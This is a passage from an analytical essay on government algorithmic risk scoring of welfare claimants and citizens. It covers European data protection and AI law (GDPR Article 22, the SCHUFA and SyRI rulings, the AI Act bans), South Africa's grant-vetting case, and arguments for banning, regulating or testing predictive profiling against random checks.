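The Ministry of Justice's assurance that the project is only research is weaker than the same assurance about life2vec. Statistics Denmark keeps its data from the authorities that make decisions, as the law requires. The ministry is responsible for prisons and probation, and its staff already use risk scores to manage offenders. It therefore has records that identify people and a service that could act on the predictions, so putting the research into practice would require fewer changes than with life2vec.

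In 2025 the Danish government proposed a bill that would let its security and intelligence service, PET, collect large datasets and analyse them with machine learning. The justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, argued that PET needed modern tools to detect terrorism and espionage in more data than any analyst could read. Human rights and privacy groups objected that the data would include many people who were not suspected of anything.

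Hummelgaard's argument has some force, because a service allowed to look only at known suspects cannot find unknown ones. But the search has the same statistical problem as the British project, and it would look for an even rarer target in a population that may include most of the country. A security service also works in secret, so people it wrongly singled out would seldom find out and could not correct the records that made them look suspicious.

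## What data protection, equality and AI law allow

As the Danish intelligence bill illustrates, a parliament can usually give an agency the power to reuse records, and the dispute is then about what that law must contain. In the European Union, the main limits come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It allows public authorities to process personal data for tasks that the law gives them, but they must follow its principles.

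### Purpose limitation

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle requires an authority to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further use that is incompatible with them. Suppose a hospital records a patient's new address to send her appointment letters, and the benefits agency wants it to check whether she lives alone. The hospital would normally have to refuse, because the two purposes have little to do with each other.

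A statute can override the refusal. The GDPR lets national law authorise an incompatible use if the measure is necessary and proportionate for a listed public interest, such as taxation or social security. If parliament passes a law requiring hospitals to report addresses to the agency, and the law meets that test, the agency may have them. Purpose limitation therefore allows such reuse, but requires the state to pass a law and defend it in court.

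Statisticians do not need such permission, because the GDPR treats statistical use as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. Administrative bodies can therefore share records with statisticians quite easily, but statistical confidentiality prevents statisticians from passing them back.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The three exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, decisions to which the person explicitly consents, and decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's rights. A welfare agency can realistically use only the third exception.

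Organisations that produced scores used to argue that they made no decisions, because somebody else acted on the number. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. The company told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but called the weights a trade secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

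The court held that Article 22 applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, which met the requirement of a significant effect. Producing a score is therefore itself the decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

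The CJEU was trying to close a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims had the same problem, because they did not know why the score was high.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court also ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure that produced the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

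### Does a fraud flag count?

The SCHUFA case concerned loans, so whether it applies to benefit checks is open to argument. In the housing benefit example, the city used the score alone to choose whom to inspect, but who lost money depended on what the inspectors found. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on whether an inspection by itself significantly affects people.

Whether an inspection is serious enough to count probably depends on what it involves. A letter asking for one payslip is unlikely to be enough. Suspending the payment, as the Dutch tax authority did, is almost certainly enough, and a Swedish parent who waits weeks for money also has a good case. A home visit in which inspectors count toothbrushes falls in between, though it is hard to call trivial. The score must also have been decisive. Copenhagen's staff dropped most of the cases flagged to them, so the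 city could argue that it did not draw strongly on the flags.

A flag that falls under Article 22 can still be lawful. Under recital 71 of the GDPR, national law may authorise such decisions for purposes including "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring". That law must provide for sound statistical methods, correction of errors and protection against discrimination, and it must let people contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The CJEU has said that the law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, such as purpose limitation. For a welfare agency, Article 22 therefore mainly determines whether it needs a specific law with safeguards. Recital 71 also says that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals are not binding, but this one would count against an automated version of Gladsaxe's family scores.

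### The SyRI judgment

The Netherlands had a specific law for its fraud detection system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), but The Hague District Court struck it down in February 2020 (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

SyRI could link 17 categories of data, including work, fines, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, health insurance and whether someone had to take a civic integration course. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not fit one of these categories. Municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project.

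The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that also compares benefit records for municipalities, joined the files and replaced names and service numbers with codes. It then applied a risk model that gave points for each indicator, and more for rarer ones. It decoded the records of people whose total exceeded a threshold and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed apparent mistakes and decided whom to report. The minister could keep a report for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. Agencies told the minister the results of their investigations, which the inspectorate could use to adjust the model.

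The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare facts and did not predict offences. One of its examples was a couple who claim as single people from two addresses but live at one. Comparing records in this way is close to a factual check, while adding up points across many indicators looks more like risk profiling. The judges could not tell which of these SyRI did, because the state refused to disclose the model and its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour.

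The court tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology to do it. But it held that the law did not strike a fair balance, because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. People had no way to defend themselves against a risk report, and the law did not require anyone to tell them that one existed. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, so the system might have linked fraud to poverty or a migration background, and nobody could check whether it had. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, but no independent party assessed the combined file beforehand.

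The judges in the SyRI case said that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8. They distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies had exchanged a limited set of data and used profiles justified by objective criteria. They also upheld the separate provision that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud. They did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR, but they held that a risk report has a significant effect on the person even if no sanction follows. This gives some support to the argument that a flag falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

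The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to establish effectiveness in advance to show a pressing social need. An inaccurate system might therefore survive a legal challenge if the law behind it were more transparent. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI". It gives four partnerships of public bodies, mostly concerned with crime, a legal basis for analysing personal data together.

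### South Africa's automated means test

A South African judge found the checks used to screen applicants for a welfare grant unconstitutional, even though they were factual checks rather than predictions. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020, pays R370 a month to working-age adults with almost no income. The social security agency, SASSA, checked each applicant against government databases and asked banks whether more than R624 had entered the person's account that month.

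In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, decided in January 2025, Twala (2025) held that the checks breached the rights to equality and social assistance. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, so people were still listed as students or taxpayers after they had stopped studying or paying tax. The bank check was fully automated and counted every deposit as income. A woman whose sister sent her R700 towards a relative's funeral would have been over the income limit. Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

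Twala accepted that the state must protect public money from fraud. He objected to checks that the state knew were unreliable, and concluded that it kept them to reduce the number of recipients and save money. His order limits "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, allows new evidence on appeal, and requires SASSA to accept applications at its offices. It also invalidates the rules that provide for the database and bank checks. That last part seems broader than his reasoning requires, since the state could have kept the checks to prompt questions without using them to refuse applications.

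Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes a larger fall, from 16 million recipients, but the judgment gives 15.8 million as the number of applications. The regulations also lowered the income limit, so automation cannot explain the whole decline. Gaffley writes that automated decisions are "not inherently unlawful" but need monitoring.

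The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026) reports that the applicants cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals, which they called a "massive red flag". The high rejection rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were right, because the appeal tribunal had only the information that the applicant had originally given. The state warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

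Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled on 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. An appeal normally suspends an order in South African law, so the applicants' victory has not yet changed the vetting.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

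Under equality law, a system may not treat some groups worse than others without a good enough reason. An authority discriminates directly when it treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. It discriminates indirectly when it applies a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law allows almost no such justification for direct discrimination by ethnic origin.

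Human rights law uses a similar test and is stricter about some characteristics than others. Amnesty International calls race, sex, religion and similar characteristics "suspect" grounds, meaning that a court starts by presuming that a difference in treatment based on them cannot be justified.

The language test in the earlier example is a proxy for origin. The model used only the test result, not origin, but it flagged 70 of 500 migrants and 51 of 500 people born in the country. A court would probably not call this direct discrimination, because 300 of the migrants had passed the test and ten of the people born in the country had not. If a variable applied to all migrants and nobody else, using it would be much the same as using origin.

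The gap between the two groups is evidence of a particular disadvantage, so the city would have to justify using the language variable. The city's aim of paying the right amount is legitimate. To show that the variable is appropriate, the city would need evidence, preferably from random checks, that people who have not passed the test make more errors.

Necessity is harder to show. Suppose the city finds 36 errors among the 121 people it flags. Without the language variable, it would find 34 errors among 121 people, and about 60 of those inspected would be migrants. The variable therefore leads to two more errors found and ten more inspections of migrants. If people make these errors because they misunderstand the form, translating it would prevent some of them without inspecting anybody. A judge could reasonably hold that the variable fails the necessity test, even though it makes the model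 more accurate.

A claimant in the EU has to present facts that suggest discrimination before the authority must prove otherwise, but she will rarely have the rates for each group. Poverty has weaker protection than ethnic origin because EU equality directives do not list it. A parent who received a high score because of a low income would have to rely on the European Convention or national law.

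### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

Welfare scoring can be allowed or banned under the EU AI Act, depending on its purpose and the data it uses. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the Act's bans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fraud detection is allowed if it has a clearly defined purpose and follows EU or national law. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* reports that an agency may not rank people's likelihood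 of welfare fraud using unrelated data such as origin, skin colour or behaviour on social networks.

Rotterdam's model used a claimant's past benefits, which are plainly related to welfare, and whether the claimant played sports, which is hard to connect with it. It also used the length of the claimant's last relationship, whose relevance is debatable because living with a partner affects entitlement. The EU guidelines would therefore lead a city to examine its inputs one by one. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* notes that they are not legally binding. The reference to national law also gives governments some control over the result, and SyRI was itself based on a national law.

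A second ban covers AI systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A model that used age, address and family size to predict criminal benefit fraud would come close to being banned. An agency could probably avoid the ban by predicting "incorrect claims" instead, because an incorrect claim can be a mistake rather than a crime. This vague label would make a fraud model easier to defend, but also misleading.

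Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

### High-risk duties, postponed to December 2027

Systems that the Act does not ban may still count as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency might argue that a model which only chooses whom to inspect does none of these things, but the argument is weaker if a flag leads to a suspended payment. A listed system that profiles people counts as high-risk even if the agency calls it a minor or preparatory tool.

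The developer of a high-risk system must check the training data for bias, test the system's accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that staff can oversee it. A public authority must assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it, register it and tell people when it is used in decisions about them. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. These duties would have made it harder for Rotterdam to leave its bias-testing script unused.

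The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into line. A welfare agency can therefore keep using a high-risk model for some time without meeting these duties, although the Act's bans and the GDPR already apply.

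### Looser rules on automated decisions

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in early 2026, allows significant automated decisions in most cases if people can learn about them, comment, contest them and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act also defines a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for an agency to avoid these rules by having an official merely approve the computer's choice.

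The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, separately from the AI amendment. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would make it easier for companies to use such decisions for contracts. It would keep the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it would change less for a welfare agency than for a bank.

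### Systems and people outside the rules

The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably not apply to the monthly signals about Dutch benefit claimants, South Africa's bank check or Robodebt's averaging, although Robodebt did more damage than many predictive models. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exception, so a European version of Robodebt that sent out debt notices without anyone examining them would need a law that authorised it and provided safeguards.

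National security is a wider gap, because both the AI Act and the GDPR exclude it. If the Danish intelligence service searched the data for suspects, it would therefore answer mainly to Danish law and the European Convention on Human Rights. A separate EU data protection directive covers the police, and it lets governments inform people late, or not at all, if telling them would harm an investigation.

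Many people never use their rights because they do not know that an agency scored them. OQ could complain because a lender had refused her a loan, but a claimant whose score stayed just below the threshold receives no letter. The GDPR normally requires an authority to tell people when it obtains their data from somebody else, but not if a law expressly provides for the transfer, as is usual with linked registers.

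Regulators can investigate without a complaint, though they too need to know where to look. Sweden's data protection authority, for example, acted after journalists published their findings. In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court declared the two individuals' claims inadmissible, but the civil society groups won without having to show that SyRI had ever flagged anyone they represented.

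## Where the line should be drawn, and what the disagreement turns on

European law forbids some kinds of scoring and attaches conditions to others, but it leaves governments considerable freedom to decide whether to score their residents at all. People who have studied the same failures disagree about what governments should do. Some would ban risk profiling, and others would allow it under strict conditions. Some think a good model improves on the official it replaces, and a few would let governments use registers only to answer questions about groups.

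### A ban in policing, migration and social security

Amnesty International wants states to prohibit risk profiling in these three fields and to switch off the systems they already run. The ban would cover predictions about places as well as people, even where an official makes the final decision. It would also cover rules that people write by hand. The organisation points out that developers can convert a neural network into an equivalent set of rules, so a law that exempts rules would be easy to evade. Authorities could still make factual checks and select people by lottery.

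The main argument is that discrimination is part of the method, so better engineering cannot remove it. An authority has to build its profile from recorded facts, such as a person's job, housing, household and earlier dealings with the state. Past discrimination has affected all of these, so each still carries a little information about origin after the entry for origin is deleted. Amnesty International quotes a remark on crime prediction from a 2012 magazine article: "if you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything". A model used to find offenders in such data will select people from marginalised groups more often.

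Under human rights law, the state would have to show that such unequal treatment was necessary. Amnesty International argues that a correlation is not enough, because it does not establish that the recorded trait has anything to do with the offence. Amnesty cites *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic*, in which the European Court of Human Rights refused to accept scientifically contested tests as a reason for sending Roma children to special schools. It also argues that saving money cannot justify unequal treatment, since the EU's top court has rejected purely budgetary reasons for it.

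In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against using machine learning to predict a person's future and decide something on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports and web pages about such systems, then examined eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all eight. One objection is that if an agency gives people a real chance to contest a prediction, it loses much of the speed and low cost that made the model attractive. Wang and her colleagues do not call for a blanket ban, but they ask developers to prove that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

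In the Netherlands, a state commission set up partly because of the childcare scandal came close to the same conclusion in May 2026. Its *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) advises the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and to check either everyone or a random selection. One of its examples is the tax authority's rule of thumb "high benefit, high risk". The rule treated people with the lowest incomes as high risk because they received the highest benefits, though it may have seemed financially sensible.

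The commission also worries that many agencies select the same people. Suppose five agencies each check 15% of one group every year and 3% of everyone else, a fivefold difference. If the agencies choose independently, about 270 in 10,000 members of the first group will face three or more checks in a year, compared with fewer than 3 in 10,000 other people. That is a hundredfold difference, which no agency would find by auditing its own model.

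In June, the member of parliament Beckerman asked the government to carry out the commission's advice (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The government plans to answer the motion together with the commission's final report. The Dutch police have already declined similar advice from their scientific advisory board, which told them in 2025 to stop trying to predict individual behaviour. The police leadership called the advice understandable but said it could not ignore developments in AI.

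### Permission under strict conditions

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) urges authorities to be extremely reluctant to profile people, but doesn't call for a ban. Its framework, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), says race may never count towards an estimate of whether someone has broken a rule. An authority may use other criteria if it can justify any unequal effect and does everything possible to prevent discrimination. The short version for staff, *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), tells them to profile only if there is no other way, and to use random checks if they doubt the profile works.

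The framework defines profiling broadly enough to include a spoken instruction, a paper checklist and an officer's own choice of whom to stop. This breadth is probably the best argument for setting conditions on profiling instead of banning predictive systems. If a model is banned, officials will still choose people somehow, and under the framework their hunches have to pass the same test as the model.

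A draft Dutch technical standard, open for consultation since March 2026, would require an agency to show that its profile serves society's aims as well as its own, consult the people affected, test the system in practice and pass an independent audit before using it. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme welcomed these requirements and observed that much existing profiling seems unable to meet them. The Dutch probation service, for example, had long used a risk algorithm called OxRec, and stopped only after inspectors examined it.

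Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) starts from the premise that it is impossible to remove every bias at once. Correcting one kind can strengthen another, so authorities should know which kinds they are choosing. In the council's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), its chair, Johan Busse, says the important question is which forms of bias society is willing to live with. The council's example is a tool that estimated newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment, partly from whether they were of "non-Western origin". The Danish equal treatment board found in 2022 that the tool did not discriminate unlawfully, but the council replies that a lawful system may still be ethically indefensible. The Danish tool used origin to help decide who might need support, whereas a Dutch authority could not use it to decide whom to inspect.

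### The case that scoring beats the alternative

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) that some decisions need a forecast but no theory of causes. A farmer deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought has to know whether dancing causes rain, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain. On this view, an inspector choosing files only needs a forecast of where the errors are, because she can find out the reasons when she gets there. This directly answers Amnesty's demand for a causal theory.

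In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan tested a predictive model on bail decisions in New York City. No one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers evaluated the model's choices using the outcomes of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. In their simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The gains might be smaller in practice, since real judges could use the model badly.

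Marco Battaglini and colleagues, in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (2022), studied tax audits of Italian sole traders. They estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with an equal number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%, and the money paid back by 29%. A study of Brazilian municipalities by Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni found that a model using local budget data could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as random audits. Most moral objections to risk profiling do not apply to this model, because it scores local governments rather than people.

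Supporters add that inspecting honest people harms them, so a method that does it less often is kinder and costs less. They also note that outsiders can test a model on a million files, but can't test a caseworker that way.

### Registers for knowledge about groups

Savcisens and colleagues forbid any use of life2vec to judge individuals, and the German constitutional court took much the same view of census answers. This rule could hardly apply to every administrative file, since a tax office has to know what a named person earned. A workable version would let agencies look up the facts that decide a claim but bar them from predicting anything about a named person, even to help. That version is stricter than Amnesty's proposed ban, which concerns enforcement.

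The argument for using registers to predict outcomes for groups but not individuals is that group forecasts are more reliable and do less harm. A forecast for a district can be accurate even if the forecasts for its residents are poor, and it doesn't lead the state to contact any of them. Knowledge about groups can also lead a government to change its rules. If register data show that parents with irregular shifts often misjudge their childcare hours, the agency can calculate the benefit monthly, which also prevents errors among parents whom no model would have flagged.

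The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme also wants to keep this use. It says data can help map and reduce inequality, provided the people described give explicit consent and help shape the policy. A consent requirement would be hard to combine with a register, which is valuable because it includes nearly everyone. If the people who most distrust the state refuse, the figures on discrimination will leave out those most likely to have experienced it.

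A rule that registers may describe only groups would also end individual scoring that seems to help, as in the American child-protection trial. Supporters of the rule have to accept that loss or explain why child protection is an exception.

### Yield on the same budget

The clearest published comparison of risk profiling with random checks comes from DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which visited students to check whether they lived away from home. Amnesty International reports that 28% to 39% of the students selected by the risk profile had a wrong grant, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% in a random sample.

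| Per 1,000 students checked | Chosen by profile | Chosen by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grants found | 280 to 390 | 36 to 38 |
| Students checked whose grant was correct | 610 to 720 | 962 to 964 |

Amnesty International objects that the profile was wrong more than six times out of ten. This is true, but the lottery was wrong more than nine times out of ten, and finding 300 wrong grants by lottery would mean checking about 8,100 students. Choosing students by the last digit of their phone number would find the same 3.7% as a lottery, so Amnesty is mistaken in saying that almost any targeted selection will beat a lottery when an offence is rare. The large gap between the profile and the lottery suggests that the profile contained real information.

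The more serious objection is that this information probably came largely from a discriminatory criterion, or from something staff did between the score and the visit. Algorithm Audit could support only one of the profile's three criteria, the distance to the parents' home, and that criterion was closely linked to migration background. Inspectors may also have been quicker to conclude that a student lived with her parents if they knew she had a high score. The government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, and any calculation of what the profile saved should include that cost.

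Other agencies' results are less impressive. Rotterdam estimated that its model did 50% better than random selection, and Amsterdam's model hardly improved on its caseworkers. The National Fraud Initiative reported the largest savings, £510 million, but it relies mainly on matching records, so it is better evidence for factual checks than for scoring.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of studies comparing the predictions of mental health practitioners with those of statistical methods. In the most rigorous studies, the statistical methods were more accurate by a modest margin, about 13%. Caseworkers differ from psychologists in many ways, but there is little reason to think their predictions of fraud are much more accurate. The child-protection trial suggests that giving a score to a team that also discusses the case may work better than using the score or the team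 alone.

Hardly anyone has compared risk scores with factual checks. Checking what people declare against wage records is cheap, and a mismatch is itself evidence, but such a check cannot find cash earnings or a live-in partner who keeps another address for appearances. An agency would presumably run the factual checks first, so it needs to know how many more cases a score finds among people whose records show no mismatch. The studies from Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the Netherlands' student finance agency do not measure this.

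A clear gain in detection may still be the wrong measure of success. Amnesty International argues that an agency trying to reduce fraud should show that fraud has fallen. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt explained in *Against Prediction* (2007) how profiling can increase detection without reducing offences. Suppose 2,000 claimants in a profiled group make 200 false claims and 8,000 others make 400. The agency moves its inspectors to the profiled group, where 10% of claims are false rather than 5%, so it finds more false claims. Fear of inspection prevents 10 false claims there, but the others notice that nobody checks them and make 30 more. The detection rate has improved, but the total number of false claims has risen from 600 to 620.

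The same example weakens the comparison with the umbrella, because inspections change what claimants do, while carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. An agency that wants less fraud therefore needs to know about causes.

An agency could settle much of this with an experiment. It would run its factual checks on everyone, then have a model, caseworkers, a simple published rule and a lottery each choose 1,000 of the remaining claimants for inspection. Inspectors would not know which method had chosen a file. At that size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four percentage points between two methods that both find errors in 30% of cases. The agency would count money recovered, honest people inspected and decisions overturned on appeal. To measure deterrence, it would have to use different methods in different regions and track the error rate in random samples for several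 years.

### Whether agencies can correct bias enough

Those who argue that technical corrections cannot remove bias usually cite Amsterdam, where new biases appeared in the live pilot after the city reweighted the data for nationality. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme also concludes that technical corrections alone do not remove the risk of discrimination.

Research on American tax audits suggests that some of the bias comes from the aim officials set for a model, which they can change. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated that the tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not record race. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low earners. In simulations, a model designed to avoid audits that find nothing tended to select Black taxpayers more often,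 but a model designed to find the most unpaid tax did not.

Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing $1,000 and another has a 30% chance of owing $20,000. An agency that wants to avoid audits that find nothing will choose the first, while one that wants the most revenue will choose the second, because the expected amounts are $800 and $6,000. In this case the fairer aim also brings in more revenue, so it's hard to maintain that every profile must burden the same people. But officials still have to choose the fairer aim, and Amnesty International can fairly reply that they rarely have.

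A lottery doesn't remove all unfairness either, because it spreads checks evenly among benefit claimants but includes only people poor enough to claim. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023), by William Boning and colleagues, estimated that an extra dollar spent auditing the richest tenth of American taxpayers brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for those below the median income. A government that wanted to recover money fairly might start by moving inspectors from benefit checks to tax audits of the rich.

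Whether a correction is good enough depends partly on which measure is chosen, and experiments can't settle that choice. Once an agency has chosen a measure and a tolerable gap between groups, it can test the model on live cases, but only for large groups. Suppose it wants to know whether a model wrongly flags 15% of migrant mothers and 10% of everyone else. It needs about 680 people with correct claims in each group to detect that difference reliably. If migrant mothers are 2% of claimants, it will have to inspect about 34,000 people at random to find that many. For small groups, the evidence will usually be missing, so the decision will depend on who has the burden of proof. Amnesty International and College voor de Rechten van de Mens both place that burden on the authority. The authority could meet it more easily for a letter asking for a payslip than for a home visit.

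### The score or the penalty

In the example based on the Dutch childcare rules, the model tripled the total debt, while the strict rule multiplied it by sixty. Robodebt ruined people without using a predictive model. Both cases suggest that a government that bans scoring but keeps its penalties will prevent only a small part of the harm.

Amnesty International argues that selecting a person for a check is itself a harm, because the authority treats her as a suspect before she has done anything, and clearing her later does not undo that. The SyRI judgment gives this some support, since it treated a risk report as significant in itself. The officials who ran the Swedish and Danish systems disagree. Neither side has much evidence about people an agency checked and then cleared.

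Random checks could show how being checked affects people. Because a lottery decides who is checked, researchers could use registers to see whether people who were checked later claimed less, moved house more often or fell ill more often than similar people who were not. Any difference among people who faced no penalty would be the effect of the check itself. If that effect were close to zero, the case for a ban would rest on equal treatment alone. If many eligible people stopped claiming, even an accurate flag followed by a polite check would do serious harm.

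The first changes a government should make don't depend much on where the line is drawn. Amnesty International also wants cautious penalties and a burden of proof that stays with the state, and most supporters of scoring could accept both. These changes would protect people whether they were selected by a model, a tip from a neighbour or a lottery.

### Judging today's safeguards by a later government

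The Dutch population register was a respectable administrative project until the German occupation. Immigrants in the United States gave the tax office their addresses under an assurance of secrecy, which a later administration set aside. Someone who takes such cases seriously will judge a database by what the worst plausible future government could do with it, and will give little weight to the current minister's intentions.

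Historical evidence can't show how likely this is. Seltzer and Anderson collected cases of abuse but did not count the registers that nobody abused, so we can't calculate a rate of abuse from their list. Researchers could study every country that kept a population register across a change of regime and record what happened, but there would be few cases, and they would differ in almost every way.

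A ban on scoring gives little protection against a hostile later government, which could train a new model within weeks from the same records and for most purposes would need only a list of people. Restricting registers to the study of groups may even leave such a government more data to take, because statisticians need linked files on the whole population. Pseudonyms help only while the key linking them to names is kept secure. The risk from later governments is therefore mainly a reason to limit what the state records and links, and it applies to a statistical office as much as to a fraud department.

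Scoring adds some danger because it leaves behind scores and lists of suspects, like the Dutch tax authority's fraud list, and gets staff used to acting on them. An agency can easily reduce this added danger by deleting scores after each round of checks.

A government could test how easily its registers could be misused. It could ask a small team to list everyone with a parent born in a particular country, and record how long the work took and how many names were wrong. It could then delete or separate some of the records and have the team try again. If the second list takes months and is mostly wrong, those records were a real danger. If it takes only an afternoon, the government will have to remove much more, or accept that residents depend for protection on the law and the officials who apply it.
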